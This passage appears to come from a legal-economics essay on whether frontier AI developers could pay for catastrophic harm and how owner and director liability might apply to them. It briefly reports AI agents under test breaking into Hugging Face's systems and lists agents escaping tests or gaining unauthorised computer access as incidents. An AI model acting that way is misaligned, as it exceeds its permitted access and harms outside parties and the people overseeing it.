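Large holdings are more common than they were when Hansmann and Kraakman wrote. Grundfest wrote in 1992 that relatively few institutions held as much as 1% of any company's shares. Romano and colleagues cite figures from March 2016 showing that the fund manager Fidelity held more than 5% of 1,309 companies. They argue that such investors have the expertise to watch managers and would use it if they had enough at stake. That is plausible for a few dangerous firms, but no fund manager can closely supervise 1,309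 companies.

Some firms may be too complex for anyone to supervise well, including their own boards. Romano and colleagues think owners with more to lose would then want the firm to shrink. This could reduce the possible harm even if the owners never learned to judge a particular safety measure.

Owners could also replace managers' share options with money that the managers forfeit after a disaster, or stop waiving directors' liability in the company's charter. In the example, a contract that made the director without shares forfeit a little over $15 million after a disaster caused by neglect would have the same effect as a legal liability of that size. Effective owner liability could therefore lead companies to impose a form of director liability themselves.

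Owners can pass on to a manager only as much of a loss as the manager can bear. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked whether the law should punish employees when their company is already liable. Their model allows for employees who cannot pay for the harm they cause. A company can dismiss such employees or withhold their pay, but it cannot take money they do not have. The state, unlike a company, can also imprison them. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) suggest that prison, although costly, may be a second-best alternative when a person's assets are too small for a fine to deter.

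Timing is another obstacle. Steinbuch argues in *The Executive Internalization Approach to High Risk Corporate Behavior* that executives who knowingly or recklessly put the public at risk keep much of the gain from short-term profits, while shareholders bear the eventual cost. If the annual chance of disaster is 1%, an executive who stays for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before one happens. Owners would have to hold back pay for many years after the executive left, and good candidates might demand much more pay in return.

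Heavy penalties on a whole firm can weaken supervision inside it. Hamdani and Klement show how this could happen in professional firms such as Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its conviction. Their argument concerns penalties that threaten the firm's survival, so it may not apply to outside shareholders who owe a fixed sum. It is still a reason not to assume that greater liability for owners always leads to closer supervision of employees.

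Akey and Appel found that pollution rose most where executives' pay increased with the volatility of the share price, which is some evidence that pay transmits owners' incentives to managers. But each subsidiary in that study had a parent that could give its managers orders. Nobody has shown that thousands of scattered shareholders would pass on their exposure to liability as effectively, so firms with no dominant owner most need separate director liability.

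### Using both regimes

The law can combine owner and director liability. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Kraakman noted that most scholarship on how to divide liability had explored the reasons for holding both firms and guilty employees liable. Similar reasoning supports holding both owners and directors liable. Director liability can apply after an $8 billion accident, but owner liability provides much more money than director liability after a $100 billion disaster.

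Owner liability and director liability can also make each other more effective. Owners who might have to pay another $20 billion have less reason to waive directors' liability or insure them fully. Directors who risk their own money have a reason to take care even if the shareholders are too scattered to press them to. Directors who fear personal liability might waste the firm's money on precautions, but the owners would have a reason to object. The owners would still bear at most $40 billion of a $100 billion loss, so they are unlikely to demand too much care themselves unless the firm's work brings large benefits to others.

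Combining the regimes adds less when a founder controls the firm. A founder with 20% of the shares would lose $4 billion in the $100 billion disaster and owe another $4 billion as an owner. Owing a further $50 million as a director would add little to that $8 billion.

But the founder might not be able to pay either bill. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that extra liability has no effect on investors whose whole fortune is in one company, because they already lose everything when it fails. They consider it implausible that an investor in a large bank would have more than half of their wealth in its shares. That is much more plausible for the founder of a successful company. After the $8 billion accident, the founder would still own shares worth about $2.4 billion, so a $50 million claim for neglect would reduce the founder's wealth.

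## Could AI developers cause harm they could not pay for?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include some of the richest businesses in the world. In separate articles late in 2025 on whether these companies could pay for a disaster, Trout saw little danger that the largest would be judgment-proof, while the legal researcher Ben Gil Friedman thought that no developer could pay. They disagreed mostly because they had disasters of different sizes in mind.

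### Twenty billion dollars or sixteen trillion

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, asked whether a developer could pay $20 billion in damages. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most insurance any company can buy, not as a prediction of how much harm AI might cause. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars, and a few companies combine several such policies.

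Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would pass this test easily. In mid-2025 each had assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. Trout describes the assets as net, but the tables he cites list total assets, before subtracting debts. The difference hardly matters for a $20 billion bill, since such profitable companies could pay it out of their earnings.

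Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. Their main assets were algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, which creditors could not easily sell, and employees in California are free to join a rival. Trout thought OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money if their investors stayed confident. He considered xAI less likely to go bankrupt, partly because Elon Musk backed it. But under limited liability Musk would owe xAI's victims nothing, so his fortune would help them only if he chose to invest more of it in the company.

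Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that the race for market share does more than a shortage of assets to make developers take too little care. He suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is only a guess about two people, but if he is right, making owners pay more would also change developers' behavior less than the theory predicts.

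In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that no single AI developer is likely to be able to pay for harm on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, or Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Somebody might cause such harm by using AI to disable infrastructure or spread a virus worse than Covid-19. Friedman would make the rest of the industry cover what the developer could not pay.

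A company with several hundred billion dollars could pay for a hurricane, but no company could pay for a pandemic. Courts would not award the pandemic's full $16 trillion cost, because it includes business losses that tort law rarely compensates. Even a tenth of that would be $1.6 trillion, 80 times the sum in Trout's test.

Actual harm has been much smaller. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. In September, The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. So even if the attack had destroyed the company, its owners would have lost less than $20 billion.

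### How much Anthropic could pay

Trout's figures quickly went out of date, at least for Anthropic, which published its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. At the end of 2025 it had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, so a $20 billion judgment would have taken nearly all of it. Six months later it had $131.7 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

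The public share sale brought in about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A private sale to technology companies raised another $26 billion, bringing the total to about $237 billion, ignoring whatever Anthropic has earned or spent since June. The company's operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, mostly because of an accounting adjustment for notes it had sold to raise money. The notes convert into shares, so they became more valuable as the company did.

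The table shows how much of four possible bills Anthropic could have paid from this money if it had no other creditors.

| Damages | At the end of 2025, with $20.28 billion | After the share sales, with about $237 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (Trout's test) | All | All |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | 16% | All |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 24% |
| $16 trillion (Covid-19 in the United States) | 0.1% | 1.5% |

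Anthropic could therefore now pay for the smaller of Friedman's two disasters if it still had the money. It may not, because it raised the money in order to spend it. The company has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing power, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), or roughly $800 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* points out that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup such spending. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

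These contracts could also reduce what victims receive if the company fails. Suppose a disaster leaves a developer with $237 billion in cash and $500 billion of damages to pay. With no other creditors, its victims would receive 47 cents on the dollar. If its suppliers also claimed $300 billion for cancelled contracts, and ranked equally with the victims, everyone would receive about 30 cents on the dollar, and the victims would collect $148 billion instead of $237 billion. Suppliers could reduce their claims by selling the computing power to somebody else, but there might be fewer buyers after an AI disaster.

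### The other developers

Alphabet is in an even stronger position. Understanding AI found that at the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies outside banking with more cash than Anthropic. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion for AI by selling shares, and that SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and other hardware for AI. The share sale would increase the amount that people harmed by Meta could collect, at least until Meta spent the money. The leased chips would not increase what people harmed by SpaceX could collect, because the leasing company owns them.

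Victims may also be unable to collect from a wealthy parent company if a separate subsidiary trained and released the harmful model, so a group's total assets can overstate how much its AI developer could pay.

OpenAI is harder to assess because it has not yet listed its shares. Mint reports that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic made a small operating profit.

### Why market value would not pay the victims

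Anthropic's share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, more than six times its cash. Most of the difference is profit that investors expect the company to make in future, and victims can't seize profit it hasn't yet earned. The company could try to sell new shares, but investors would pay little for a business that had just caused a catastrophe and owed more than its assets were worth.

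Victims might receive the business itself through a reorganisation, but only at its value after the disaster. Suppose a developer has $200 billion in cash and investors value its future profits at $1.3 trillion, so it appears able to pay for $1.5 trillion of harm. It then causes $1 trillion of harm. Customers leave, governments ban its models, and the expected profits lose 90% of their value. The developer now has $200 billion in cash and a business worth $130 billion, so the victims can collect at most $330 billion.

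These valuations can fall sharply without any disaster. The Arizona Daily Star reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed some of its finances. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

An AI disaster would probably also hurt the investors best placed to rescue a developer. The companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately in November were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, all of which depend to some degree on demand for AI.

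Market value is a better guide to how much the owners have to lose. If a disaster would destroy a company worth $1.5 trillion, its owners have a strong reason to prevent it, even if no court would hold them liable. Trout criticises the standard theory for ignoring the future profits owners stand to lose. But the owners would lose the same $1.5 trillion whether the disaster cost $2 trillion or $20 trillion, and they might lose very little if nobody traced the harm to their model.

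### What insurers would pay

Insurance would add little to what a developer could pay after a catastrophe. Developers can buy policies that cover professional mistakes, injuries, property damage and cyberattacks, but few of them mention AI. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect these policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as a chatbot giving false information. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is unclear.

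As their losses grow, more insurers are closing this gap by excluding AI from their policies. Trout writes that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, plans to offer new exclusions for generative AI. If most insurers adopted these exclusions, developers could lose cover even for small accidents.

Insurance cover for large disasters is already limited. Trout thinks it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. A cyberattack that shut down a power grid would probably fall under the last exclusion. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any single mistake. In one of Trout's examples, a data breach affects 100,000 customers, who file 50 lawsuits. With a limit of $5 million, the insurer pays no more than that for all 50 lawsuits combined.

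### Would a developer be liable?

Even if a developer has enough money to pay for the harm it causes, victims can collect only if it is liable. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), the fullest study of AI developers' liability, finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them in the United States.

The Hugging Face intrusion resembles a hypothetical case in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. The paper says the developer might well be liable for failing to contain the worm. The rules on defective products, some of which impose strict liability, would probably not apply, because they cover only products that a company has sold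 or distributed. The same gap exists when somebody steals a model.

Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, even for models on sale. In 2025, a federal court in Florida ruled that a chatbot was a product in a case about a teenager's suicide, which the companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026. Many similar lawsuits against OpenAI concern suicides, and one concerns a man who killed his mother after a chatbot allegedly encouraged his delusions. The damages in each case would be a tiny fraction of OpenAI's resources. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports a newer and broader suit, in which a group of advocacy organisations accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

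Some serious harm would fall outside the law of negligence. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds customers, they generally have no negligence claim against the developer, because their loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow such claims where an AI system does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Courts might also resist very large claims. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they consider an "enormous" bill unfair or bad for society.

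Most of the new legislation that Ramakrishnan lists deals with chatbots. California lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots and bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. A 2026 Florida bill would let minors and their guardians claim up to $10,000 for each violation by a companion chatbot's operator. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would go further by letting people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability.

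To address catastrophic risks, California and New York have also passed laws requiring frontier developers to adopt safety plans and report incidents. These laws could help victims indirectly, since courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

### Misuse by somebody else

Friedman's worst cases involve people who use AI to attack others, so the developer would have to pay only if the law held it liable for somebody else's crime. Courts usually excuse a defendant if nobody could have foreseen the misuse. Developers would find it hard to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, because they have warned about it themselves. Mint reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentions the danger of new bioweapons. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that American states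 may likewise differ over AI.

Ramakrishnan thinks developers should sometimes be liable for misuse, but that strict liability would go too far. He gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to steal money from a digital wallet. Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the victim, however careful the developer had been. It might then stop offering lessons that help many honest people. Romano and colleagues made a similar argument about banks, whose profits do not reflect their benefits to the rest of the economy.

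American courts are unlikely to add AI to the abnormally dangerous activities that carry strict liability. They usually require that such an activity be uncommon and that the danger come from the activity itself rather than its misuse. The first condition will become harder to meet as more companies develop powerful models.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence law fails when a model behaves dangerously in a way no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, for example, has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This reply is convincing when the danger was known in advance, but it helps victims less when a jury accepts that the release was reasonable.

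### Proving what caused the harm

Victims also have to show that the developer's carelessness caused their injury. If a company skipped some safety tests, they must prove that the tests would have led it to fix the model or hold it back, not just that the model did the damage. Weil thinks this requirement is another reason to prefer strict liability.

Courts have often relaxed the requirement to prove causation, however. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have followed the warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further and ruled that a jury may infer that negligence caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. Ramakrishnan expects judges to treat AI developers the same way.

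This helps only if the victims know whose model was involved. A criminal might use AI to steal someone's bank password without leaving any sign that AI was used. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of how people use it, but once it publishes the model for anyone to download, there may be no records. Publishing a model can thus make misuse more likely and the developer harder to sue.

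### Care when the damages exceed the developer's assets

Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence for the reason Shavell gave, that it can encourage care in companies too poor to pay for all the harm they might cause. In his main example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would cost $5 trillion under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would take everything it owned. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had taken reasonable care, in which case it would owe nothing. Ramakrishnan adds that this possibility would give the company's lawyers a good argument for precautions.

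A second example shows how much the result depends on the developer's wealth. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose between three sets of precautions. The last column, calculated from his figures, adds the cost of the precautions to what a strictly liable developer could expect to lose.

| Precautions | Cost | Risk of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's total expected cost |
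|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive precautions are best for society, because they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would take only the basic precautions, because they would cost it the least overall. If the law of negligence required the advanced precautions, the developer would comply, because complying would cost it $50 million, less than the $60 million it could expect to lose otherwise.

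Ramakrishnan believes that a negligence rule would also give the developer a significant incentive to take the comprehensive precautions, but with these figures the incentive is too weak. The comprehensive precautions would cost $200 million even if they removed all liability, while taking only the basic ones would limit the developer's expected cost to $60 million. The developer would need about $30 billion of assets before it took the comprehensive precautions under negligence, and $37.5 billion under strict liability, so the choice of rule matters less here than the size of the developer's assets.

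Ramakrishnan also worries that liability of either kind discourages developers from looking for dangers. A company that tests its model thoroughly can use the results to show that it took care. But the same results may help victims prove that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew the risk, which could expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. Regulators and courts rely heavily on developers to discover what new models can do, so if a developer chooses not to look for a danger, everyone else could remain unaware of it.

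## How would owner liability and director liability apply to AI developers?

Few people have proposed either regime specifically for AI developers. LoPucki lists AI first among the new technologies that make limited liability for torts more dangerous, but his controller statute would cover every industry. *Corporate executives should have more personal liability for a company's actions*, published by the Canadian think tank C.D. Howe Institute, argues for a narrow exception to limited liability for controllers, because some systemic risks are irreversible and hard to regulate or insure. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes making AI executives personally liable, because lawsuits take years and would probably end in fines too small to matter to their companies.

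The most detailed text is a model bill for American states, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over how it develops, trains, tests or releases models. It exempts passive investors, lenders, and board members without that authority. A chief executive could therefore owe the full damages along with the company, even without owning shares, although a court might read the definition more narrowly.

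Nobody seems to have adapted Romano and colleagues' plan for shareholder liability or Armour and Gordon's plan for director liability to AI. The designs and illustrative figures that follow are therefore extrapolations from banking.

### Who owns the developers, and who controls them

After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%, according to The American Bazaar. *OpenAI completed restructuring* reports that the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and that its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Parameter describes a leaked table of owners from April 2026, in which the Foundation held 25.8% and the chief executive, Sam Altman, held nothing.

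The people with formal power over an AI developer may not be the ones who control it. When the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman in 2023, pressure from employees and Microsoft brought him back within days. Weiss (2026) lists informal control among the things that plans for governing AI start-ups overlook.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing its shares, identifies it as a Delaware public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company whose initial members are the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have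 no financial interest in Anthropic, elects directors who will make up a majority of the board. However, thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

Most of Anthropic's strategic partners hold Class N shares, which generally have no votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12% and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. It also reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes shares owned by two charities, which would bear any losses on those shares.

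Founders control the other large developers more directly. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half the votes at Alphabet through shares with extra votes. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held about 13% of Meta's shares but about 60% of its votes. Fisch (2026) describes similar arrangements at SpaceX, which owns xAI, including additional powers for Elon Musk and protection from shareholder lawsuits.

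| Developer | Main holders of formal control | Large investors with less control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft |
| Anthropic | Founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Amazon, Google and other strategic partners |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | SpaceX's other shareholders |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Investment funds |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Investment funds |

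### Which owners could pay

Microsoft is the easiest of OpenAI's owners to collect damages from. Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring* quotes a joint statement that valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion at the time of the restructuring. Paying that much would hurt Microsoft, but it has annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and plenty of assets that American courts can reach.

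The Foundation is much less able to pay. OpenAI raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026), which made the Foundation's 25.8% stake worth about $220 billion. If OpenAI became insolvent and each shareholder owed the former value of its shares, the Foundation would owe that amount just as its main asset became worthless. Anything it paid would come out of its charitable funds. It has promised an initial $25 billion for medical research and technical safeguards for AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

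Founders whose wealth is mostly in one developer have the same problem, because they lose little when other companies suffer. *Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2023) lists "controller wealth concentration" as one factor that determines whether a controlling owner has a financial reason to avoid harming other companies. Musk also owns a large stake in Tesla, so he has more to lose outside SpaceX than a founder with only one company.

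Many employees also have much of their wealth in their employer's shares. They would contribute little to compensation, but they often know more about a model's dangers than outside investors do, so even a small liability might encourage them to raise concerns. But they might ask for cash instead of shares, which would remove that incentive.

By contrast, foreign state funds such as the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC, which both invested in Anthropic in 2025, could afford large payments, but collecting from them may be difficult. American courts can hear many claims that arise from a foreign state's commercial activity, but a judgment is of limited use if the fund keeps its money elsewhere and its home courts won't enforce it. A statute could require these funds to leave collateral in the United States when they buy shares in a frontier developer.

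Rules that make only controlling owners liable would miss much of this money. Under Goodhart and Lastra's proposal, some large investors could avoid extra liability by giving up their votes, as Anthropic's strategic partners largely have. Those partners can still influence a developer through the terms of their funding, such as a revenue target, which encourages the developer to sell more rather than to be more careful. Pro rata liability on all shares, with or without votes, would cover them.

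Controller liability could also penalise the safety measure of having disinterested trustees choose a company's directors. LoPucki would extend liability to controllers who own no shares, which might include the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board. These trustees get no share of the profits, so few sensible people would serve if they could lose everything they owned in a disaster. A better rule would exempt disinterested trustees from owner liability and hold them only to a duty of care.

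### How to measure the danger

Romano and colleagues would charge bank shareholders more if their bank were more central to the financial system. A legislature would need a different measure for AI, and computing power is the easiest to check. The Future of Life Institute's bill would cover developers that have used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in a training run, though legislators could change that threshold. Computing power is a reasonable test of which companies to cover, but it is less useful for deciding how much each should owe, because owners could lower that amount only by training less, however many safeguards they added.

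Revenue is also easy to check, and gives a rough idea of how many businesses would suffer if a model stopped working. But an unreleased model earns nothing and can still be dangerous. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, measure the danger more directly. But if higher scores meant higher liability, developers would have another reason not to look for dangers, a problem that already worried Ramakrishnan. The law could remove much of that incentive by having outside evaluators run the tests and giving any untested model the highest score. The score should also fall when a developer adds effective safeguards.

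The size of the basic charge matters more than the score. Romano and colleagues start with the full average share price, P, and add to it. For Anthropic, valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, a danger score of 0.5 would make shareholders liable for $2.25 trillion. Many could not pay that while the value of their other AI investments was collapsing. With R as the score, from zero to one, a smaller payment per share might be:

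P × (0.05 + 0.15R)

Anthropic's shareholders would then owe between $75 billion and $300 billion, and an investor with $10,000 of shares would owe between $500 and $2,000. Lowering the score from 0.8 to 0.4 would reduce the total by $90 billion. If shareholders had a 0.1% chance each year of having to pay, this reduction would save them $90 million a year on average. That saving could justify some extra safeguards, but is modest for a company with quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion.

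The formula also needs a share price. OpenAI's shares aren't listed, so a regulator would have to use the price from its latest funding round or commission a valuation.

Valaquenta, in *Of Equitable Liability*, would leave the price of liability to a market. To keep their limited liability, shareholders would have to buy renewable certificates from regulated underwriters. If H is the harm for which the firm is legally responsible and A is what the firm can absorb, the certificates would cover:

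(H − A)^+

The plus sign means that the amount is zero if the firm can pay in full. If a developer had $237 billion and owed $500 billion, the certificates would cover the remaining $263 billion. If the chance of such a disaster were 0.1% a year, a fair price would be $263 million a year before the underwriters' costs. That is less than two cents a year for every $100 of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion.

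Owners could easily afford this, but underwriters probably couldn't supply it. They would need $263 billion available, about 13 times the most insurance that Trout thinks any company can buy. IBTimes Australia reports that Anthropic has warned investors that damages from a catastrophic incident might be too large to insure. The market could still be useful for smaller disasters, and its prices would show how risky outsiders thought each developer was.

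### Rescues of strategic companies

Governments may rescue a leading AI developer because they want its technology for defence or fear losing it to a rival country. A public rescue should therefore trigger owner liability here too.

The threshold that Romano and colleagues suggest for banks would be far too high for AI developers. Ten per cent of Anthropic's market value at listing is $150 billion, so the government could pay for damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina without shareholders becoming liable. A fixed threshold of $1 billion, the same as the model bill's figure for property damage, would work better for companies with such high valuations.

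A government could also rescue a developer without spending anything, by passing a law after the disaster that limited what victims could claim. Shareholders would keep their company, and victims would in effect pay for the rescue. A statute could treat such a law as a rescue and send shareholders' payments to a fund for the victims. Ordinary government contracts should not count as rescues, since officials may buy AI services from a developer that needs no help. Support could count if it followed a serious incident and came on terms that no private customer or lender would have offered.

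No statute can stop a later legislature from excusing the owners. Some of those owners would be important technology companies, and demanding large payments from them all at once could deepen a crisis. Letting solvent owners pay over several years would make the rule easier for a government to enforce.

### Subsidiaries and shares sold early

When an AI developer is part of a larger group, the parent should pay before its own shareholders do. If SpaceX ran xAI as a separate subsidiary and xAI caused more damage than it could pay for, SpaceX would cover the shortfall. Its shareholders would owe extra only if SpaceX became insolvent or needed a rescue. The same would apply to Alphabet and Meta. If parents didn't have to pay, a group could limit its liability by putting its most dangerous models in a poorly funded subsidiary.

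The model bill is weak here because it covers parent companies only if they exercise day-to-day authority over AI development. A parent could avoid liability by appointing the subsidiary's managers and leaving daily decisions to them. The Supreme Court set a similar limit on parents' liability for polluting plants in *Bestfoods*, and Akey and Appel found that pollution rose afterwards. Making a parent automatically liable for any AI subsidiary it controls would remove this incentive to stay uninvolved.

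Owners may also sell before the harm appears. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027, a founder sells all her shares in January 2028, and criminals use the model to cause a disaster in January 2030. The founder would owe nothing under Romano and colleagues' rule, which covers people who owned shares in the last twelve months. If the release was wrongful, she would still be liable under LoPucki's rule, which is based on ownership at the time of the wrongful act.

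LoPucki's date suits controllers of AI developers, because companies usually keep records of when they released a model and who approved it. But the wrongful act may have happened before the release, when managers skipped a test, or after it, when they failed to stop thieves copying the model, and different people may have been in control each time. Applying a similar rule to ordinary shareholders would mean tracing years of trades, so it would be simpler to use the twelve-month period for them and pursue former controllers for longer. Controllers who sold large stakes could also have to leave part of the proceeds in a trust for several years, so that some money would be available for claims.

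### When directors should owe something

Armour and Gordon's trigger, a large loss to the company, makes sense for a bank, because a bank's failure harms the public. But an AI developer can harm many people while losing little money, and its large losses need not harm the public.

| Event | Large loss to the developer? | Serious harm to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| A failed training run wastes $10 billion | Yes | No |
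| The developer pays $8 billion for an accident | Yes | Yes |
| AI agents escape a test and attack another company | Perhaps not | Possibly |
| Criminals use a model to cause $100 billion of damage, and the developer is not liable | Perhaps not | Yes |

A trigger based on the company's loss would apply in the first case, where the public has no reason to care, and could miss the last two. Even $1 billion in damages would be less than 1% of the cash Anthropic held in June 2026. A trigger based on harm to outsiders would fit the rule's purpose much better.

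Legislators could take the threshold from existing texts. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supports, SB 3444, would protect developers from some lawsuits over "critical harms". According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), these include the death or serious injury of 100 people, $1 billion of property damage, and the use of AI to develop weapons, such as biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which wants to make developers more liable, chose similar figures for deaths and property damage, so there may be more agreement about which events are catastrophic than about who should pay.

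If directors could be liable only after 100 people had died, many might never expect to face a claim. A second trigger could cover serious incidents that caused little harm, such as the theft of a dangerous model or an AI system gaining access to outside computers without permission. This would serve the same purpose as Armour and Gordon's low threshold for losses. But it might lead managers to hide incidents, so the penalty should be much lower for a company that reports promptly and higher for one that does not.

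Neither event should make directors liable without proof of neglect. Directors who funded the tests, read the results and acted on them should owe nothing if a model still behaved in a way nobody expected.

Making harm to outsiders the trigger for liability would also change who can claim. Damages in a derivative suit normally depend on the company's loss, so they might be zero when only outsiders were harmed. The law would have to set a separate payment, let a public official claim it, and give the money to victims or the state. This would resemble Schwarcz's duty to the public, or British fines on senior bankers, more than an ordinary shareholder suit.

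The model bill already gives state attorneys general a similar role, with civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation and no cap where critical infrastructure is involved. A $5 million penalty would be negligible for a company worth $1.5 trillion but significant for most outside directors.

### Oversight and public benefit

American officers and directors are not normally liable for their company's AI violations unless they took part in the wrongdoing (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, *Corporate Governance 2026*, 2026). Claims against an inattentive board would rest mainly on the duty to monitor. Petrin (*AI Accountability from the Outside In*, 2026) notes that nobody has yet tested this duty on AI. But a company whose main product is a potentially dangerous model could hardly argue that safety was less central to its business than food safety was to Blue Bell's.

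Petrin also points out that if nobody could foresee what an AI system would do, it is harder to show that directors failed to watch for it. Warnings reduce this problem, because a board cannot easily call a harm unforeseeable once a jury has awarded damages for it or the company's own tests have revealed it. After an American jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms that harmed a user, the legal scholar John Coates asked what the boards of Meta and Alphabet would do with that finding.

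In the longer run, Petrin expects managers' personal fault to matter much less, because AI will make more of a company's decisions. He thinks courts may then ask whether managers set up sound processes and controls. A duty to measure and limit risk, like the one Armour and Gordon propose, could survive that change better than liability for individual decisions.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom to be cautious. Delaware law requires those directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated public purpose. Shareholders of a listed company can sue to enforce this duty if they own $2 million of shares or 2% of the company, whichever is less. At Anthropic, $2 million is little more than a millionth of the company's value, so enough shareholders could qualify to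 sue.

Winning damages would be much harder. Directors generally satisfy the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, and people outside the company cannot enforce the duty. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance these interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith, so the company can still waive damages. Public benefit status would therefore protect directors who delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, but it does little to hold them liable for releasing a model too soon.

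### What a published safety plan proves

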